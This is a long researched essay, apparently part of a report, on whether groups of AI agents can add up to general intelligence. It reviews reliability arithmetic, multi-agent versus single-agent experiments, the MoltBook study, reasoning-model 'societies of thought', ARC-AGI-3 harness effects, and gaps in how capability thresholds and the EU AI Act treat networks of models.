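Passing work between agents can also introduce errors. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable have about a 60% chance of all succeeding, but if a different agent does each step, there are nine handoffs as well. If each handoff is 95% reliable too, the chance that every step and handoff succeeds falls to 0.95^19, or about 38%.

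Verification can recover much of this loss. Suppose a checker examines every step and handoff, catches 80% of the errors and never rejects good work. Each time it finds an error, it allows one more try. The chance of getting through each step or handoff is then

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and the chance of getting through all nineteen is 0.988^19, or about 80%. The table compares this with other arrangements.

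| Who does the ten steps | Checks | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 60% |
| Ten agents | None | 38% |
| Ten agents | One check at the end catches 80% of failures; one complete rerun | 57% |
| Ten agents | A check after every step and handoff catches 20% of errors; one retry each | 46% |
| Ten agents | The same, but each check catches 80% of errors | 80% |
| Ten agents | The same, but each check catches every error | 95% |
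| One agent | A check after every step catches 80% of errors; one retry each | 89% |

Checks along the way help more than an equally good check at the end, because an agent can redo one faulty step without redoing the other eighteen steps and handoffs. The benefit depends heavily on the checker's quality. A copy of the agent it checks may have the same blind spots and catch closer to 20% of the errors than 80%. A second try may also repeat the first mistake, although the calculation assumes that every try is independent.

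The last row shows that checks help a single agent too, so they don't count as an advantage of the team. Ten agents have to be better than one at something else to make up for the handoffs. Without any checks, each specialist would have to be about 99.5% reliable at its step for the team to match a single agent that completes all ten steps correctly 95% of the time. That level of reliability is plausible for some jobs, such as adding up a column of figures, but not for most open-ended ones.

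### Quality

Reliable teamwork will not help if a problem is too hard for everyone on the team. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks they can divide up and work on at the same time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

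The difference between collective and quality intelligence matters if some problems require an idea that no weaker mind could have, because no number of weaker minds would then equal one better mind at those problems. Similarly, a hundred people can move a heavier load than one, but they cannot clear a high-jump bar at 2 metres if none of them can jump higher than 1.5 metres.

Suppose each member of a group has a chance *q* of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* members solves it is

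1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each member's chance of solving a problem, *q*, is 1%, a group of a hundred has about a 63% chance of solving it, and a group of five hundred has more than a 99% chance. If *q* is zero, a group of any size has no chance. So the argument applies fully only to problems that the members could never solve, although a chance of one in a billion is nearly the same as zero.

*AGIs as collectives* notes that developers may face a trade-off between spending money on making individual AIs more intelligent and spending it on running more copies of them. Suppose a laboratory can afford either a hundred copies of a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem or ten copies of a better model with a 15% chance. If the copies' attempts were independent, at least one of the ten would succeed about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the hundred. Real copies make many of the same mistakes,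 which reduces the benefit of adding more copies of either model.

Human institutions can do things beyond any of their members, which is the usual reply to the argument about quality. A company can design an airliner, for example, but no engineer could design one alone. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence, though superintelligent only in a limited sense. Because every engineer in the company is already generally intelligent, the airliner is evidence that general minds can form a more capable whole, but it doesn't show that limited ones can form a general whole.

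Institutions may also gain less from extra members than expected. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blames poor organisation. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of these commenters, who worked on graphene, says that each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. These are forum comments and the count of advances is disputable, but under either explanation, adding scientists brings diminishing returns.

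Kilov offers better evidence that some apparent differences in quality come from separable skills. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, could only draw 3–3 against an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. This time both players had computers to calculate tactics. Part of Kasparov's superiority was evidently a skill a machine could supply. But six games against one opponent are a small sample, and the players still chose the strategy.

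Simple parts can, in principle, make up a better mind. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program step by step. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A million clerks who each did one operation every ten seconds, and lost no time coordinating, would need about 23 days for each word. Together they could answer questions about physics that none of them understood. But the quality of the answers would come from the program, which the clerks could not have written by doing arithmetic.

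Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires outstanding performance "across many very general domains", so he does not claim that collectives must be narrow. According to the reading guide, he thinks each form of superintelligence has a different "direct reach", meaning the tasks it is suited to, but the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A collective that could not have a certain idea might still build a mind that could, in which case at least one of its members would no longer be limited.

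### Learning

Suppose a translation agent learns that a client's "week 1" means the first full week of January, but the scheduling agent doesn't and books a delivery for the wrong week. If specialists cannot share what they learn, each will repeat a mistake that a single mind doing both jobs would make only once. A collection of fixed specialists therefore lacks the ability to learn, which Bostrom includes in general intelligence.

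Companies ran into a version of this problem in the 1980s with expert systems, which were programs that applied rules to a specialist subject. Programmers collected the rules from human specialists, and someone had to rewrite them when the facts changed. Developers built hundreds of these systems, but Bostrom writes that the small ones brought little benefit and the large ones were expensive to build, check and update.

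Today's agents could do better, because the collective can learn even if its members stay the same. The translator can write what the client means by "week 1" in a shared record, and a thousand other agents can read it before their next job. Developers can also use the record to retrain the agents. Similarly, a well-run firm writes down a procedure so that it stays in use after the employee who invented it has left.

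A collective can also replace members that have become a hindrance. Kilov cites a study in which expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced one they knew. A person can't easily discard old habits, but a firm can delete an outdated tax program and train another.

However, a lesson in a shared record helps only an agent that can adapt it to its own work, and people are often bad at this. In another study that Kilov cites, students learned to solve a mathematical problem about plants in a garden and then tried problems with the same structure about arranging a band and packing biscuits. Even when the researchers told them which numbers corresponded, only 50% to 68% succeeded. A collective therefore doesn't have to adapt lessons perfectly to match people. But if no member can adapt them and retraining doesn't help, the record will fill up with lessons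 that are useful only in the field they came from.

### Composition and division

These arguments are easy to confuse with two simpler ones that are fallacies. The fallacy of composition is to infer, without further reason, that a whole has a property because its parts do. An encyclopedia is heavy even though each of its pages is light. Inferring that a whole is narrow because its parts are narrow is the same mistake. A brain can speak and do arithmetic even though no single neuron can. Krakauer and colleagues give a physical example of properties that appear only at a larger scale. Physicists describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule, and no single molecule has a pressure.

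A collection's competence depends on how its agents fit together, so the narrowness of each agent does not by itself determine whether the collection is general. Colour is different because it doesn't depend on how the parts fit together, so a wall made entirely of red bricks is red. But showing that narrow members don't imply a narrow whole does not show that the whole is general. A million agents that never read one another's messages remain separate agents, just as a heap of neurons in a dish is not a brain.

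The fallacy of division is to infer that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. An economy can produce a telephone from raw materials, but it doesn't follow that any worker in it could. A related mistake is to infer that a property of the whole cannot also belong to its members, as if a soprano couldn't be loud because the choir is. Even if humanity's general intelligence is collective, it doesn't follow that intelligence is never individual. People depend on an inherited culture, but each child also brings some of the ability, as the apes raised among people showed.

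### What a general collective would have to do

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents is a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. This test is a good start, but a network could pass it by solving only a sufficiently long list of known tasks. The arguments about orchestration and learning support a stricter test, under which a collective of limited agents would count as generally capable if it met five conditions.

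1. It handles unfamiliar tasks about as well as people do, over about the same range. The tasks must include some that turn on one difficult idea, as well as large jobs that divide neatly.
2. No single member could do the same alone. A collective with a general member is still general, but its generality doesn't come from the combination.
3. The collective itself decides how to divide a task and whether the result is good enough, even when a mistake would take months to show. If people outside it make these decisions, the general system is the agents and the people together.
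4. Facts reach the agents that need them, and the collective catches errors quickly enough for long jobs to succeed.
5. What it learns from one task improves its work on different ones, and it keeps the improvement when individual members leave.

A large company meets most of these conditions but fails the second, because each of its employees is generally intelligent. A termite colony easily meets the second but fails the first. The human brain is the clearest case of a system that meets all five, if we count its cells as agents, but those cells grew together over many years, and nobody assembled the brain from finished specialists.

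## Experiments comparing groups of AI agents with single agents

Researchers can test whether AI agents achieve more together than alone by giving a group and a single agent the same tasks and comparing their scores. Groups have scored from 70% lower to 81% higher than the single agent. Some of this spread comes from differences between tasks, and much of the rest comes from how much computation the researchers gave the single agent.

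### What a fair comparison requires

The single agent should be the group's best member, as the definition of collective gain requires. It should also have every tool that any member of the group has, so that the experiment doesn't just measure the value of the tools.

Equal computation is harder to arrange. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers often count tokens to measure how much work a model does. When *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, they write *KT* answers, and from the second round on each agent also reads the others' latest answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

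*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers from one agent, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call to the model. With five agents, three rounds and answers as long as the questions, this comes to 15 + 40 × 1/2 = 35. A fair opponent for this debate is one agent with 35 attempts.

The simplest way to use many attempts is to take the most common answer. This method, known as repeated sampling or self-consistency, works because a model chooses its words partly at random and doesn't make the same mistake every time. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each yes-or-no question right, the majority of five independent answers will be right about 68% of the time. The samples don't form a collective, because no answer affects another. A group of agents therefore has to do better than repeated sampling to show that interaction helps. Many early papers compared a group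 with one answer from one model, and credited the group with gains that repeated sampling might have produced.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a 2025 study by Choi and others to illustrate the problem. In the study, five agents debated questions from several benchmarks. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and the debate raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote among the agents' first answers, before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate seemed to help when compared with a single answer, but it lowered the group's accuracy by about three points compared with the initial vote.

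Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then re-examined nine published studies. Groups beat a single agent's single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer led when the single agent was sampled repeatedly. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer had been small enough to be due to chance. On average, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that were sampled repeatedly or given the same budget. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may understate how well groups perform across the field as a whole.

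Experiments rarely give a group and a single agent exactly the same amount of computation, but unequal comparisons can still be informative. If a single agent does as well as a group while using no more computation, the group has gained nothing from interaction. To show a gain, the group has to beat a single agent that used at least as much computation as the group.

The result also depends on what the researchers measure. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compares a single agent with an orchestrator and its helpers at explaining why software tests failed. The single agent used more tokens, but many were repeated input that cost less to process, so it finished about three times as fast at about half the cost. Engineers preferred the single agent's report in one scenario and the group's in the other.

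### Which tasks gain from a group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Centralised groups had an orchestrator, decentralised groups debated as equals, and hybrid groups had an orchestrator and some discussion between workers. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

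| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Searching the web | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and an orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent followed leads one after another and covered fewer of them.

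The planning task requires an agent to make an object in the video game Minecraft, where each action depends on the previous one. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object in three steps. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, while a third checked a list of materials that all the agents could already see. The extra agents had nothing useful to do, and their messages used tokens the group needed for planning.

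Even in financial analysis, communication between agents may explain little of the gain. The independent group, whose agents never communicated, did worst but still gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for the best group. Several agents searching separately apparently found more than one agent did, and coordination added the rest of the best group's gain.

Centralised groups must have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, although Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the budgets as equal. The groups succeeded about as often overall (46% against 47%) but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This makes their losses at planning more convincing, since they lost despite using more tokens. The gain on financial tasks is harder to interpret because the study did not compare the groups with a vote among repeated attempts by a single agent.

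The researchers also fitted a statistical model and concluded that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that this rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four groups would beat the single agent. The rule is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for a group to correct.

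The evidence for it is weaker than 15 out of 16 suggests. Each case included only 20 tasks, so a single agent's score could easily fall well below its true level by chance, which would make almost any other system look better. The 45% figure also depends on a statistical relationship between team size and the single agent's score. Kim, Gu and colleagues treat that relationship as only suggestive, because it became much less certain when they accounted for having just six benchmarks.

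### Results at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win when budgets are equal. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that the members of a group write about *C*. According to a theorem known as the data processing inequality,

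*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A summary of a contract can't contain more information about the contract than the contract itself.

The theorem guarantees an advantage only to an agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads. A lawyer with one hour may do better with a good summary than with 900 pages, and language models also overlook details in long texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect groups to catch up when the material is long or confusing. The theorem also assumes that the single agent can read everything the group knows, which may not be possible if some of the information is private.

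Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where it was founded. They limited the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of group, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100, debates averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say that models hardly reason with so few tokens.

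With a limit of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% in a debate and 60.0% alone on one set of questions. But Tran and Kiela found that token limits were unreliable for Gemini models. Groups produced more visible reasoning than single agents under the same nominal limit, so this exception may reflect a larger token budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test that counted every token. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debated 250 exam questions and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the range of chance, but the debate used 40% more tokens. In another condition, each agent received messages about a different question instead of the other agents' arguments. Accuracy fell only to 55.0%, so most of the debate's accuracy did not depend on what the agents told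 one another.

Some equal-budget results favour groups. In a mixture-of-agents system, several models answer a question and another model reads their answers and writes a new one, sometimes over several layers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, with comparable computation, this method beat repeated sampling by 2.7 percentage points, and debate beat repeated sampling by 1.3. In an experiment in *DIANOIA* (2026), repeated sampling stopped improving at about 77.2% after 15 samples, while a mixture of agents reached 84.2% as its budget grew. A model that reads all the answers can combine the correct parts of several wrong ones, while a vote can only choose among the answers given. Groups may therefore be more useful once extra votes stop helping.

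Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system reports a much larger gain, but the group and the single agent did not have equal token budgets. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 and helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research test. Anthropic estimated that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the group had nearly four times a single agent's usual budget. On a related test of finding information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

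Anthropic accepts that much of the benefit comes from using more tokens. It argues for groups because one agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, whereas each helper starts with its own empty memory. This is a good reason to build a group, even if a single agent with enough memory could in theory do the same work. A company that wants a thorough report may be willing to pay four times as much for it. But the result doesn't show that the group makes better use of each token.

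The best argument for dividing work among agents comes from very long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to agents separately. An agent that makes one mistake per 10,000 steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly alone. Small steps keep the amount of text small and let several agents vote before the next step begins. But someone has to divide the task correctly first, which can be difficult when the task isn't a puzzle with known rules.

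### Copies of the best model or a mixture

A group might do better if its members were different models with different weaknesses. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) supported this idea, reporting that several different models consistently gave better results. It also found that some models were better suited to particular roles. WizardLM, for example, contributed useful first answers but was poor at combining other models' answers.

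*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested a simpler alternative that combined several answers from the best model alone. This beat the mixture of different models by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. It also did better on average on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Mixing models adds diversity, but it usually also adds weaker models, whose bad answers can outweigh the benefit. Mixing helped in some cases, so the choice depends on how similar the models are in quality and how different their strengths are.

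Kim, Gu and colleagues found much the same on web searches. Centralised groups that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only strong models, while mixed groups that debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher. Groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse for all three companies' models.

That last result counts slightly against the objection that the orchestrator must supply most of a group's intelligence. But the "weak" orchestrators were still general language models, and searching the web is easier to organise than many other tasks. An orchestrator that understood only a narrow subject might have failed.

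### How groups go wrong

In "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" (2025), Mert Cemri and others examined failures in seven popular systems for running groups of agents. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they covered more than 200 tasks and found that groups often performed little better than single agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

| Category | Approximate share | Example |
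|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Nobody has defined an agent's role or told it when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs |
| Verification and ending the task | 21% | The group accepts a wrong result or stops too early |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work. Only failures between agents are unique to groups, since a single agent can also have vague instructions or stop too early. We therefore can't infer from the shares how many of these tasks a single agent would have completed. Cemri and colleagues found that better prompts were not enough and that lasting improvements would require changing how the systems are built.

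Agreement can also be harmful. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. Many failures appeared only after agents had seen one another's answers. Groups agreed too early, ignored an agent who was right, or failed to recover from a mistake. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates on exam questions, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer by the end 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five answers given separately.

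A simple model explains why discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. If half the agents start out right, the round corrects 10% of the whole group and misleads 5%, so accuracy rises to 55%. If 80% start out right, it corrects 4% and misleads 8%, so accuracy falls to 76%. With further rounds, both groups move towards

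0.20/(0.20 + 0.10) = 67%.

Discussion helps groups that start below this level and harms those that start above it. The level depends on how often agents persuade one another of the truth and how often of something false. A reliable outside check, such as running a program to see if it works, can raise the level by rejecting changes that make an answer worse. The model assumes that the two rates stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

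Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested whether agents can pool facts when no agent has all of them. Each of five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them knew four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also knew two of the six facts that favoured the right one. When the agents voted without discussion, they chose correctly 7.7% of the time. Debate raised this to 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. One copy of the same model that could read all the facts scored 92.5%, using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

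The agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of cases. When all five agents favoured the wrong candidate, an agent changed its choice only 4.4% of the time. These results are strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B is bad at pooling information, but better models may share more. They also show why giving agents a way to communicate isn't enough to make them combine their information.

### A society of two million agents

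All these groups were small, and researchers told the agents to work together. Li and colleagues instead studied MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents can post and reply freely. They added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of academic problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many MoltBook agents use, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly on their own. On MoltBook, only 0.19% of the questions received a correct comment, mainly because 98.4% received no comments.

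Of the 35 questions that got comments, four received a correct answer. The two models alone solved five and seven. Li and colleagues also removed comments that gave a direct answer and showed the remaining comments to nine models. Three models then did better, one stayed the same and five did worse. With so few questions, the differences are weak evidence about how well MoltBook's agents reason together.

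Easier tasks also attracted few replies. The researchers posted 103 arithmetic puzzles like the one about the basketball player, and 93 got no reply. Of the 12 attempts to solve the rest, 11 were correct. In another test, agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Out of 50 posts, 35 got no replies, and only six of the 17 replies to the others were correct.

The Superminds Test is good evidence that putting millions of capable agents on one network doesn't automatically produce collective intelligence. It is weaker evidence of what they could do if they had a reason to cooperate, because nobody paid them, gave them a shared goal or rewarded useful replies. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident were far fewer but had a common task, and hundreds of them worked together. Markets and organisations also give their members reasons to respond to one another, which MoltBook apparently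 doesn't do.

### Dialogue inside a single model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a group inside one model. Reasoning models often write remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" in their intermediate steps. The researchers propose that the models reason well partly because they imitate a conversation between different points of view. Two of the co-authors, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also wrote the essay that describes intelligence as relational.

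The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built on the same foundations, and collected their reasoning. Another language model then counted four behaviours in each text: asking and answering a question, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling opposing views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include a question and answer, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective.

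The judging model also estimated how many "voices" each text contained. To check these estimates, the researchers tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the true number of speakers. Because those debates did have several speakers, the check can't establish that a text by one model contains several voices. A person working alone may also write "No, that's wrong" and try something else.

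The researchers then tested whether conversational behaviour causes better reasoning. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into 32,768 features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. One feature responded to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened this feature in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

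Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results more often and go back to try other approaches. This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning, but not that conversation in general does. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational feature. The large gain may come mainly from surprise, which prompts the model to stop and check its work.

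Training experiments provide further evidence. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for dialogue. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question itself and disagree with itself more often. They also trained copies of the model on examples written as either dialogues or monologues before the reward training. Both sets of examples covered the same problems and gave correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version scored about 38% and the monologue version 28%. With a small Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

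The Qwen model without example dialogues eventually caught up with the one that had them. Dialogue seems to help small models discover useful habits sooner. It is still unclear whether large models need dialogue or would do equally well with another way of checking their work.

One reading of the study is that even a single model's reasoning is social. Training that rewards only correct answers produces questions and disagreements within the model like those in a good team, which fits Minsky's idea that a mind is a society. On this view, groups and individuals reason well for similar reasons, and designers of AI systems can learn from research on human teams.

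The opposite reading is that a single model can have the benefits of a group without the drawbacks. Its different points of view share one memory, so every fact is available to all of them and nothing is lost in messages. This would help explain why single agents do so well in Tran and Kiela's experiments. Kim, Lai and colleagues say they take no position on whether the texts record a simulated group or one mind imagining such a group.

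The study's results are compatible with both readings, but they don't demonstrate a collective gain, because nobody can remove one voice from DeepSeek-R1 and test it alone. The voices also come from one broadly capable model, so the study is better evidence about how a general system reasons than about whether limited agents can combine to form one.

### When groups gain and lose

The table brings the experiments together. Its last column lists questions that they leave open.

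| | Groups tend to gain when | Groups tend to tie or lose when | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Agents can work on its parts side by side | Each step depends on the previous one | Open-ended projects that last for months |
| Single agent's ability | It often fails | It already succeeds about half the time or more | Whether the same threshold holds for much harder tasks |
| Computation | The work needs more text than one agent can handle | A single agent gets the same budget | Repeated attempts by single agents in long tasks with tools |
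| Information | Agents with different facts would otherwise work alone | One agent can read everything | Whether stronger models share private facts more readily |
| Members | Their strengths differ and their quality is similar | Weak models dilute the work of strong ones | Specialists that have no general ability |
| Organisation | Something reliable checks and combines the results | Agents conform, or have no reason to reply | Large markets in which agents earn money or a reputation |

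*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends groups mainly where their members differ in some real way, such as permissions, sensors, models or owners. For example, a hospital's agent may have access to records that a drug company's agent cannot legally read. No amount of computation would let one agent do the other's job, so the usual comparison with a single agent doesn't apply.

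The biggest gap in the evidence on the patchwork hypothesis is the lack of truly limited agents, since nearly all the agents in these experiments run on general language models. A group's success therefore shows at most that general agents can achieve more together, and where a group fails, real specialists with complementary skills might still have succeeded. The experiments provide considerable evidence about when engineers should use several copies of a model, but almost none about whether generality can come from agents that lack it.

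## What to test when capability belongs to a system

Anyone who tests an AI has to decide where the system begins and ends. The choices are a bare model, a model with its scaffold, a team of agents, or an open network that agents from many owners can join or leave at any time.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes teams from networks partly by whose aims the agents serve. If one agent plans a program, a second writes it and a third reviews it, all three serve the same project, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole team. In a network, an agent that buys and sells for its own user may work against other agents or the rules of the market. A tester can repeat a trial the next day with the same programming team, but an open network will probably have changed by then.

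Lee and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably infer a group's behavior from that of its members. They cite an experiment in which groups of agents developed strong shared biases though the individual agents had none. If abilities can arise in the same way, testing models one at a time will miss some of them. But a group has more parts that can vary, so it is harder to tell what produced a result. This problem already arises with a single model and its scaffold.

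### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, and models from every developer play under the same conditions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, the software condenses it (OpenAI calls this compaction) so that the model can still use its earlier work.

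OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. When an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played with the official harness, it lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. It also lost its oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize published the September comparison.

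Astra's scores also depend on the reasoning effort that the tester selects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so no single figure measures how much the harness contributes. Effort changes the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only about 3. This may be because a model that thinks longer writes better notes, which matter less once it can keep its reasoning.

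The gap shows that 62.7% was well below what Astra could achieve at these games. It doesn't show that the harness solved the rest, because preserving a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would improve on regaining their memory, but their skill at chess would not come from the memory. Both scores come from one model working alone, so the gap is not a collective gain either.

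ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the human testers kept their memories between moves, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to how people played. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

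Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the correct comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software vendor claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The claim needs independent confirmation, but if it is right, two models far apart on the Standard harness can both come close to the maximum with more help from their harnesses.

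Which harness is better therefore depends on the decision being made. The Standard score is more useful for ranking models, but a customer needs the score with the software they will use, and someone judging danger needs the highest score a user could realistically obtain. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack, so none of these scores shows that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize does not claim that it is.

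### Where testing assumes a single system

METR publishes time horizons for individual models, not for networks of agents. Suppose every agent in a network has a horizon of two hours, and a project that would take a person sixteen hours divides into eight equal parts. If each part has a 50% chance of success, all eight will succeed about 0.4% of the time. If a perfect checker allows up to five independent tries at each part, the chance of completing the project rises to about 78%. The network can then complete sixteen-hour projects of this kind more than half the time, though the published horizon of every member is still two hours.

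The network goes unnoticed only because nobody has tested it on long projects. METR could give a team the same tasks it gives a single agent and calculate the team's time horizon in the same way. The network has no advantage on projects that it can't divide or whose parts it can't check.

Leading AI developers publish capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyber-attacks, that call for stronger safeguards. They mostly apply these thresholds to their own models. If a network contains models from five companies, each company may correctly report that its model is below the threshold, while nobody tests the combination. A team built from one company's models is easier to test, because the company can run many copies together before release. The July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated, is a good reason to do so. A model that is already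 above a threshold stays above it when it joins a network.

The EU AI Act uses training computation as a rough guide to a model's ability. Under Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Such a model counts as a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

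The Act considers each model separately, so ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 operations to train all fall below the threshold, even though their combined total is twice the threshold. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training computation as computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as in pre-training and fine-tuning. Running a million copies of the finished model therefore doesn't add to the total.

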